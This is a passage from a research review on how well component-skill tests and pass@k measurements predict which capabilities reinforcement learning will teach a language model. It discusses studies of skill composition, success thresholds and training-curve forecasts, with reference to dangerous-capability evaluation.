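|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

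It is hard to tell how much of this came from learning to combine skills rather than from practising on harder problems. As training went on, the 4-billion-parameter model came to solve about 75% of the ordinary problems on every attempt, and GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt succeeds. Joining problems makes them hard enough to be useful for training again.

Two controls suggest that the model benefits from having to find the first answer and use it. Putting two problems in one prompt without connecting them gave worse results than ordinary training. Connecting them but telling the model the first answer gave about the same results as ordinary training. But giving away the first answer also makes the problem easier, so the second control doesn't fully separate the effect of combining skills from the effect of difficulty.

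Another experiment is more directly relevant to component tests. The researchers took a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 problems that it solved on every attempt. More training on these problems raised its average benchmark score by 0.4 points, even when the model made up to 32 attempts at each problem so that the researchers could find a mistake. Training on combinations of the same problems raised the score by 2.7 points. The model could still learn from combining problems it had apparently mastered.

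These experiments are the most realistic of the group and cover the largest models. But they don't settle the dispute over reweighting, because the main results are averages over single attempts, and the untrained models might have solved many of the same problems with enough tries.

### The same skills in a different arrangement

Skills can also be combined in ways other than a chain. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied how the arrangement of skills matters. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers.

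The researchers distinguish solving longer problems from using familiar operations in new arrangements of the same length, two abilities that other studies often mix up. The trained models learned to do both. The smallest solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts. To test new arrangements, the researchers removed every puzzle with the pattern A / B + C, and all its four-number extensions, from the training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns.

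Before training, the model could already write expressions with the missing patterns, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them. Training taught it when to use them, which doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. A component test that checks only arithmetic would not show whether the model uses the patterns when needed.

Some arrangements were consistently harder. For A / (B − C / D), the model has to write the first division before it has worked out the complicated part that follows, which Park and colleagues call a "lookahead bottleneck". The expression (A / B − C) / D uses the same operations, but the complicated part comes first. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model used four-number patterns whose main operation was division, its answers were right 61% of the time if the complicated part came last, 77% if it came first, and 88% if the two sides were equally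 complicated. The gaps were smaller in the larger models.

The two expressions use the same operations, so testing each operation separately would give them the same score. If this pattern holds more widely, a tester who lists the skills in an attack should also record how they are arranged, especially where the model has to commit to a plan before it can work out the details. The researchers found a hint of this pattern in formal mathematics, where 29% of the proofs from a model trained with reinforcement learning had most of the work at the end, compared with 35% in its earlier training data. They didn't have the model from just before reinforcement learning, so other parts of its training may explain the change.

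### Where the experiments agree and where they don't

In the controlled experiments, knowing the parts was not enough, and practice on combinations helped much more than further practice on the parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this again with a version of the string task. The starting model, fine-tuned on worked examples of three-function problems, solved 4.8% of new four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and on three-function problems to 42.6%. Practice on single functions helped more here than in Yuan's experiment, perhaps because the model had already seen examples of how to combine functions.

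The two studies disagree about how to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In Cheng's experiment, practising each component separately worked best. Kong and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on combinations prepared a model better than fine-tuning on single functions, even for problems with only one function. Kong's team used up to ten different worked answers to each problem, which may have made the solutions harder to memorise, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with good component scores will gain more from reinforcement learning than one that has already practised some combinations.

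It also matters whether the combinations used in training include each skill. When Kong's team left a third of the functions out of reinforcement learning, the model did worse on problems that needed them. Adding those functions back as single-function problems did not help much with longer combinations, but adding them back inside combinations did. Yuan's model combined functions that it had not used in reinforcement learning, so the ability to combine functions does carry over to others, but probably not completely.

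Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 30 billion. A frontier model is pre-trained on far more examples of combined skills, so it may need less practice, or it may already have the combinations that a small model has to learn. The researchers also knew exactly which skills each artificial task required and could check every answer automatically, neither of which is true for someone who lists the skills for a cyberattack.

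The successful experiments also began with models that could already solve some of the combined problems. Yuan's model solved some two-function problems before reinforcement learning, and Cheng's model with both skills answered 24% to 35% of the composite questions correctly. Training could therefore reward complete solutions from the start. These results don't show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when it has every component skill but never solves a training problem.

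## What must be measured besides the component skills?

A model that has every component skill may still never produce a complete solution, and then plain GRPO has nothing to reward. A forecast also depends on how often the model produces complete solutions, how long the training lasts and which problems it uses.

### Two measurements and three regimes

Qu proposes making two measurements before post-training starts. To measure full-solution support, the tester gives the model the whole problem as many times as the budget allows and computes pass@K, where K is the number of attempts. Some answers are easy to guess, so the tester also reads a random sample of the successes and reports how many rest on bad reasoning.

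For component coverage, the tester splits a correct solution from a person, a stronger model or a program into steps, and takes the model's success rate on its worst step:

c = min(q_1, q_2, ..., q_m)

where q_j is the success rate on step j.

The minimum success rate across steps is sensitive to noise. If a model gets each of a task's 20 steps right 95% of the time and the tester tries each step 20 times, there is a 79% chance that at least one step scores 85% or lower by chance. The minimum also depends on how finely the tester divides the solution. If the weakest step has an 81% success rate, splitting it into two steps at 90% each raises the minimum, although the model is the same. Qu therefore recommends reporting overall success rates on the steps as well.

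The two measurements together give three regimes and one warning sign.

| Full-solution support | Component coverage | Qu's term | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | Reinforcement learning raises pass@1 a lot and pass@k at large k only a little |
| Low | High | Composition-limited | Training can teach the combination if complete solutions are common enough to earn rewards |
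| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | Other training has to supply or strengthen the missing skills first |
| High | Low | Diagnostic mismatch | The list of skills or the test of them is probably wrong |

On this account, Yue's team mostly studied the amplification regime and Yuan's team the composition-limited one. Component tests matter most in the composition-limited regime, because a test of the whole task would show almost nothing there.

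Qu has no principled way to choose the cutoff between high and low, and suggests setting it before training and checking whether moving it changes the result. The right cutoff for support depends on the training run. A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts is out of reach for a short run but perhaps not for a long one.

### Two operations and three small models

Qu tested the framework on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 47129 becomes 71294. Operation G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 71294 becomes 01294. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one F and one G.

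Versions of three small models first learned either F alone or F and G separately through supervised training. Some then also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. Qu gave each version 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems, applied the same GRPO training, and tested it again. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO, with the later score averaged over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
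|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems in 9,600 attempts. GRPO then raised Gemma's score to 48% but did not improve the other two. Qu later found rare successes in Gemma's training logs. Before GRPO, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. The other two models probably failed because they lacked similar successes, but this has not been confirmed because Qu gives no such count for them.

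A hundred examples of combinations were enough for all three models to gain from GRPO, provided they had also learned G separately. GRPO then did more than make common solutions reliable. For instance, it raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48%.

Failing a test of a single skill is not reliable evidence that a model is safe, because the model may still be able to use that skill within a larger task. All three versions that saw G only inside 300 combinations scored at most 1% when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and GRPO raised their scores to between 17% and 40%.

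Support was the better predictor in this experiment. A rule that predicts a gain whenever the model solved at least one test problem beforehand is right for 17 of the 18 versions in the table, compared with 13 for a rule based on whether the model can perform both operations alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that component coverage predicts anything beyond what support predicts.

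Component tests may still have some predictive value. Of the nine versions with no observed successes before GRPO, only Gemma improved, and it had both skills. With 100 combinations, the models that already knew G improved and those that didn't stayed at zero, so separate practice made the later examples more effective. Cheng's comparison of models with equal starting scores is stronger evidence that component skills matter, although those models could already solve some of the composite questions.

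### Why complete solutions matter

There is also a theoretical case for measuring support. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what pre-training has to achieve for later stages to work. By "coverage" they mean something close to full-solution support, and not the component coverage that Qu measures. They compare the model with a reference source of good answers and define

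Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, π̂(y|x) is the model's probability for the same answer, and the reference supplies the answers. Cov_N is therefore the share of good answers that the model produces at most one Nth as often as the reference does, and lower is better. Suppose the reference writes a certain solution 20% of the time and the model writes it 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 200, so the model misses this solution at N = 100 but covers it at N = 1,000.

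A low Cov_N is provably both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. In this method, the model writes about N answers and a checker picks the best. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of progress in pre-training, can be misleading. In an experiment on a graph puzzle, a closely related measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted success better when N was large.

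A developer generally can't calculate Cov_N, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the reference source. Pass@k on the whole task is a practical substitute. The proof also concerns best-of-N, which doesn't change the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on reinforcement learning by varying how often models produced a particular film quotation before training. The reward was all or nothing. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to only 10%. After supervised training raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate to 14%, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 98.7%. Models that never produced the quotation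 in 10,000 attempts before training never produced it afterwards.

### Counting successful groups

These results show that successes can be too rare for reinforcement learning to build on, but they don't show where the limit lies. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured that limit in a small puzzle world. The player has to leave a room by removing obstacles such as a locked chest. A key usually opens the chest but fails at random one time in five. In some games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the player has a better chance with the hammer.

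The researchers trained small models from scratch on nine million games, which let them control how often a model had seen a player switch tools in time. Each alternative tool was the usual tool for some other obstacle, so the models had to use a familiar tool in an unfamiliar place. The researchers then ran GRPO 210 times. The models learned to switch on all nine test obstacles in 53 runs, on none in 138, and on some in 19.

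One number, which the researchers calculate from the base model, predicts which runs learn. It is the expected number of groups that contain at least one success with the new action:

D = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The sum is over all the groups in the training run, N is the number of attempts in a group, and p is the chance that a single attempt at that group's problem uses the new action and wins. Runs with about 35 expected successful groups had a 50% chance of learning to switch. The chance was about 10% with 10 expected successful groups and 90% with 80.

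The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only one of ten did when they had 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that learned from one in ten to all ten, since each repeat creates a new group.

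A larger training budget also changed what the models could learn. No run learned one very rare switch with the standard budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much training. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but it seems to draw on these same runs, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. A failed first run is also weak evidence that a model won't learn the switch later, since 21 of 30 models that had failed to learn it did so when their training continued.

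The figure of 35 applies only to this puzzle world and training recipe. Lower learning rates raised it two- or threefold, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict the threshold for recipes outside the range they had fitted. Their largest model had 85 million parameters. They could estimate very small values of p because at each decision they read the model's probability of making the winning switch directly, and sampled only the rest of the attempt. Nobody can list every winning move in a cyberattack, so a tester would have to run the whole task many times and count the successes.

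Another limitation is that every obstacle called for the same habit, trying the other tool after repeated failure, so successes on different obstacles added up. In one run, the model learned to switch tools on an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative during training. Harder tasks may have less in common. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that returning to 60 hard mathematics problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but its success rate on 293 other hard problems and a held-out set did not improve. If learning on one kind of problem doesn't carry over to others, a developer would have to count successful groups separately for each kind.

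### What a score of zero can rule out

A developer can use the formula to work out how informative a failed test is. The table below uses the puzzle world's curve, so the odds of learning would be different for a large model on a real task. It assumes a run of 6,400 groups of 16 attempts and the same success rate for every problem. The last column is for a test of 9,600 attempts, the size of Qu's.

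| Success rate per attempt | Expected successful groups | Odds of learning | Chance that the test shows no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 102 | 97% | under 0.01% |
| 0.035% | 36 | 51% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.3% | 91% |

A zero score on the test doesn't rule out learning. A model with a 0.01% success rate on the task has a one-in-ten chance of learning it, but scores zero on the test 38% of the time.

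If all 9,600 attempts fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.031%, but a rate just under that limit would still give about 32 successful groups in the training run and a 44% chance of learning. To be 95% confident that the run will contain fewer than ten successful groups, the tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row, which is nearly a third of the number of attempts in the training run. The number of test attempts needed grows in proportion to the length of the run.

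This makes Gemma's result look less surprising. If it solved each of the six training problems exactly once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 9,600 attempts would show no success about 64% of the time.

Component tests might indicate whether a score of zero is likely to hide rare successes, but nobody has yet shown that they do so accurately enough to forecast learning. In Qu's experiment, the three models with near-perfect scores on both operations looked the same on every test before training, but only one learned.

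### The problems in the training set

Gemma's rare successes came on training problems, not test problems. A model may be unable to solve a dangerous task at all and still learn to do it by practising on easier tasks, so it also matters whether the model sometimes solves the training problems before training.

For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the pre-trained model solved nearly all of those, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

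The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20, which the model could almost never solve before. Training on the easiest or hardest set helped little, and the reward soon stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence", and suggest finding it by looking for problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves when given many.

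The edge of a model's ability moves as the model improves, so a developer who regularly refills the training set with problems at the new edge could move the model towards solving a task on which it originally scored zero. The base model's score on that task would not predict this, but its scores on easier tasks might.

The same paper has some evidence that component skills matter. In another experiment, the pre-training data included zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. The researchers varied how common those school problems were and then ran reinforcement learning on both kinds at all lengths. When school problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, the model did not learn to solve them. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. The result depended on the model's basic skill in the school setting, though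 the reinforcement learning also included short school problems, which gave the model something it could solve from the start.

Mid-training complicates any early forecast because it can supply both missing skills and complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues got better results on the hardest problems when they divided a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning than when they used it all for reinforcement learning. The difference was 10.8%. A test run before mid-training could therefore be out of date by the time reinforcement learning begins.

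### Finding where a solution breaks down

Support and component coverage can show that a model has the component skills but not the full skill. Qu suggests using a handoff curve to find where the model gets stuck. The tester gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and records how often it completes the rest. This rate is H(t). H(0) is the model's ordinary success rate, so H(t) − H(0) measures how much the supplied steps helped.

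A large difference is consistent with trouble combining skills, as Qu says, but it can arise even when the model has no such trouble. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, H(0) is 35% and H(5) is 59%, because fewer steps remain. A tester should therefore compare the curve with the product of the success rates on the remaining steps. If H(5) is 59% as expected but H(0) is 2% instead of 35%, the model probably has trouble starting the solution or choosing its early steps.

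Qu's experiment doesn't include handoff curves, but Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured something similar on Countdown, the number puzzle that Yuan's and Park's teams used. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. The chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening is then

P(solve through the opening) = P(choose the opening) × P(finish | opening)

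After reinforcement learning, the model seldom chose some openings that led to valid solutions. Without help, it completed solutions through these openings 1.8% of the time. When the researchers wrote only the opening for it, the rate rose to 21.2%. In a second model, trained with GRPO, the same help raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

During training, the first model had become better at finishing such solutions, but the range of solutions it found by itself had shrunk. A component test that names each operation would not detect this problem. A person or a scaffold could also get much more out of such a model by suggesting where to begin.

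Giving a model part of a solution doesn't always help. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a model the first 80% of a human-written solution to each of 4,428 mathematics problems. The model solved 5.85% of the problems only with this help and another 3.61% only without it. Chance probably accounts for some of both figures, since the model would also solve slightly different problems in two rounds of unaided attempts. But a model may also struggle to continue another author's approach, and a flat handoff curve would then reflect the chosen solution more than the model's skills.

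### Rewards and hints during training

The threshold for learning also depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem that it solved in about 4% of attempts. With a reward only for the correct final answer, its success rate reached 10%. When the reward also included partial credit for five intermediate results, graded by another model, the rate reached 92%. Some of the trained model's solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

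If a model earns partial credit for separate steps, it can begin to learn before it has ever produced a complete solution, so component coverage might predict its progress better than support does. This is a reasonable guess, but results from one problem with a purpose-built reward can't establish it. When the researchers gave partial credit to a version of the model they had trained to avoid the correct answer, its average reward rose, but it still never solved the problem.

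A developer can also supply part of the solution during training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusts the length of that beginning so that about half of the attempts succeed. The model learns most under GRPO when a group of attempts mixes successes and failures like this. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, if the model had solved a problem in one to six of eight attempts, its success rate on that problem rose by 16 to 18 points by the next time the problem came up in training. The rise was 5 points or less at the extremes.

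Beliaev withdraws the help towards the end of training, so the final model has to solve problems without it. With the same training compute, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 2.1 times as many new problems as it did after ordinary GRPO, and one with 1.7 billion solved 1.6 times as many. A model trained this way can learn from problems on which every unaided attempt fails, so low support in the base model doesn't guarantee that training will fail.

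Both methods require someone to already know a correct solution, or at least its main steps. That is easy for mathematics problems and for security exercises with published answers. It is much harder for an attack that nobody has carried out. In that case, a developer would have to rely on rewards for the final result or on practice with simpler attacks.

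## How accurately can gains be predicted on natural tasks?

Unlike the artificial tasks, natural tasks such as competition mathematics and software repair don't come with a list of the skills they require. Researchers have mostly tried to predict the effect of reinforcement learning on these tasks from other information, such as how often the base model already succeeds. Only a few have measured anything like a component skill.

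### Which problems will a model improve on?

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tried to predict gains on individual mathematics problems. The study starts from two models with 1.5 billion parameters each: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's long written solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics. Duan gathered eight further-trained versions of the first and ten of the second, nearly all released publicly by other groups, and tested them on up to 1,532 competition problems.

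The starting models usually made 256 attempts at each problem, and the trained versions made 64. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. The Qwen model sometimes failed only because it didn't give a final answer in the required format, so Duan left out the problems where this happened often. That left 156 problems for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model.

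When a forecast of gains does badly, the forecast may be poor, or the gains may be too random for anyone to predict. To tell these apart, Duan estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the runs' average gains that any advance forecast could be expected to reach. The method splits the trained versions of one model into two halves, averages each problem's gain within each half, and measures how well the halves agree on which problems gained most. Averaging over all possible splits gives a correlation r. The average over all the runs is more reliable than the average over half of them, so a standard formula corrects for this:

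R = 2r / (1 + r)

The noise ceiling is the square root of R. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.68, R is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. The ceiling is below 1 because an average over a few runs contains some chance variation that even a perfect forecast would miss.

The ceiling was about 0.9 for both models, even when Duan compared only runs from unrelated groups, so different training runs on the same model tend to improve performance on the same problems. But this ceiling applies to gains averaged over several runs. In a single run, the pattern shared across runs explained only 28% of the variation in gains for the DeepSeek model and 36% for the Qwen model, and most of the rest was particular to that run. A developer who trains a model once therefore can't expect a forecast as accurate as the ceiling suggests.

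Duan then tested signals that a developer could measure before training. Some are based on the probability that the starting model assigns to correct solutions from a larger model in the same family. The table shows how well four signals correlated with the average gain.

| Signal before training | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Probability of a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
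| Probability of the least likely token in that solution | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on the same problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Duan calculates the share of predictable variation a signal explains by dividing the square of its correlation by the square of the ceiling. The best signal explains about 30% for the DeepSeek model (0.52² / 0.95²) and 24% for the Qwen model (0.45² / 0.91²). Combining all the signals did no better.

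None of these signals measures a component skill. The closest is the probability of the least likely token, which resembles Qu's use of the worst step in a solution. This probability was one of the better signals for the DeepSeek model and one of the weaker ones for the Qwen model. But a token is much smaller than a skill, so this result gives little evidence about how well a real component test would predict gains.

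The gains of one existing trained version predicted a new run's gains better than any of these signals. The average correlation was 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.38 and 0.22 for the larger model's success rate. Part of this advantage arises because both sets of gains were measured from the same baseline attempts. If the starting model did better than usual on a problem by chance, every run's gain on that problem looks too small, which inflates the correlation between runs. When Duan used separate baseline attempts for each version's gains, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The existing version was still the best predictor, but its lead over the larger model shrank to 0.09 and 0.07.

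This method requires an earlier trained version of the same model. Another model's version would probably be a poor substitute, because average gains on the two starting models correlated at only 0.25. Descriptions of the problems were even less useful. Duan had a language model label each problem's topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and several other features. These labels explained only 2% of the predictable variation for the DeepSeek model. Predicting which tasks a model will learn therefore requires testing that model.

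Duan's results don't cover the case where component tests could help most, because the study leaves out problems that the starting model never solved.

### Final accuracy and gain

Final accuracy was much easier to predict than gains. The signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice the share they explained for gains. To show why, the table gives the correlation between the DeepSeek model's success rate before training and each outcome.

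| Success rate before training | Correlation with final accuracy | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Over 50% | 0.90 | −0.79 |

A model that already solves a problem 95% of the time will probably do well on it after training, but it can't gain more than 5 percentage points. Final accuracy is therefore easier to forecast than the gain if you know the model's starting accuracy. This advantage disappears on a dangerous task where the base model scores about zero, because the final score and the gain are almost the same.

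Studies that report accurate forecasts have mostly predicted final scores. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and ran GRPO on checkpoints saved during pre-training. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on school mathematics and competition problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the school problems from about 2% to about 18%.

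In their comparison, a model with 4 billion parameters started and finished with higher scores on the competition problems than the smaller model, but gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased that model's gain. A developer who knew only the starting scores would have ranked the finished models fairly well but could still have been wrong about which one would improve most.

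Some of their runs on early versions didn't improve at all, depending on the random seed, and they left those runs out of the main results. Their forecast therefore applies to training that works and doesn't include the probability that training will work.

### When a higher starting score misleads

Many developers do supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and continue with the version that scores best. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that this version may not be the best one after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models in many different ways, ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) on them, and compared average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiments took more than a million GPU-hours.

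Repeating the same examples eight times instead of twice led to a higher score after fine-tuning but a lower one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples raised scores quickly but left less to gain from reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with Llama 3, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning.

Pass@64 after fine-tuning predicted the versions' pass@1 after reinforcement learning much better than pass@1 after fine-tuning did. The table shows how well each measure ranked the versions, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

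| What differed between versions | Model | Ranking by pass@1 | Ranking by pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and repetitions | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and repetitions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Another useful signal was a model's error in predicting worked solutions held back from its fine-tuning. This error rises when the model has memorised its training examples, and such models gained less from reinforcement learning. The error can only be used to compare versions trained on examples from the same source.

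Predicting a version's actual score, unlike ranking the versions, requires running reinforcement learning on some of them first. To test such predictions, Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of a random half of the versions and compared its predictions for the other half with the actual scores. They left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of these comparisons. Fine-tuning changed its scores a lot, but its scores after reinforcement learning were nearly the same whichever version training started from, so there was little to rank.

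These high correlations don't contradict Duan's low ones. Kang's team compared versions of one model by their final scores, averaged over hundreds of problems, which cancels much of the noise. Duan compared single problems by how much performance on each improved. A developer worried about one dangerous task is in a situation closer to Duan's.

### Habits that help a model improve

Success rates don't show what a model does while it works on a problem. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* after two models of similar size responded very differently to the same training. Both started with similar, low scores on Countdown, a number puzzle, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

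The researchers searched the models' written work for four habits:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller ones.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target and working back, for example by noticing that 75 is divisible by 25.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Many other differences between the two models could explain the result, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small number of worked examples that contained the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or beat Qwen. Examples with the habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length that contained only empty filler did not help,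 which rules out the possibility that Llama just needed more room to write.

They also tried a less targeted method. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the text contained the habits, rewrote them as questions with worked answers, and trained Llama further on one set or the other, each with 8.3 million tokens. Llama caught up with Qwen only after training on the set with the habits.

This is good evidence that the habits caused the difference, at least for small models on one puzzle. The habits are also components that a list of arithmetic operations would leave out. A test like Qu's, which names each operation, doesn't require the model to backtrack or set subgoals. But Gandhi and colleagues identified the habits after seeing which model had improved, and didn't use them to forecast the gains of models they had not yet trained. The useful habits may also differ by task. When Llama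 had learned all four, training strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

### Planning and execution

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) divided mathematics into three broader skills: planning (choosing the right steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (finding and fixing errors). They measured only planning and execution, because the small models they studied rarely checked their work.

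Another model listed the essential steps of a known correct solution and checked whether each attempt included all of them. If it did, the plan counted as correct. The same model then looked for mistakes in the execution of those plans. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters found a valid plan for most high-school problems, while execution improved greatly with model size. GRPO mainly improved execution, and it fixed basic errors more than advanced ones.

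In Yuan's string experiment, by contrast, training mainly taught the model to nest functions, probably because Qin's models could already plan, whereas Yuan's usually ignored the nesting. If so, a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning always improves the same kind of skill, and it would help to know which skill is limiting the model.

Qin and colleagues describe what changed but don't use the planning and execution scores to predict it. They found that gains were largest, up to 35 points, on test problems the model already solved about 60% of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved no test problems after training that it couldn't solve before.

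### Forecasts from training curves

A developer can also extrapolate from related models without testing component skills. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with up to 1 billion parameters. They found that a model's error in predicting human moves, measured after pre-training, predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster. A mathematics model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. A developer can make this forecast before reinforcement learning starts, but someone first has to train a series of related models to learn the relationship.

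Other forecasts use the early part of the reinforcement learning run itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve:

S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

S(C) is the success rate after an amount of computing C, S₀ is the starting rate, and A is the level at which the curve flattens out. C_mid is the amount of computing that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The success rate was measured on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set.

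The second half of a run can be fairly easy to predict. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its curve flattens at A = 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model scores 53% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000, so a prediction of no improvement over the second half would be off by only 3 points. Fitting a curve early enough to be useful is harder. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the fit less stable, and Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably estimate A from a run that hasn't begun to level off.

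Extrapolation also works less well outside the training subject. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to two runs on Qwen3-14B, then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably. An S-shaped curve and one that keeps rising fitted the early results about equally well, but one run then kept rising while the other levelled off. In the same study, the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on identical mathematics problems moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. A dangerous capability that appears as a side effect of ordinary training would also be outside the training subject.

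Published successes may also make gains look more predictable than they are, because they come from stable training methods. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts on a wider collection of training runs and found reward curves hard to predict. The best language model scored 0.43 on the paper's measure of forecasting accuracy, and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Forecasting models trained on public reinforcement learning runs did worse than assuming the reward would stay at its latest value. No method reliably gave advance warning that a run would fail.

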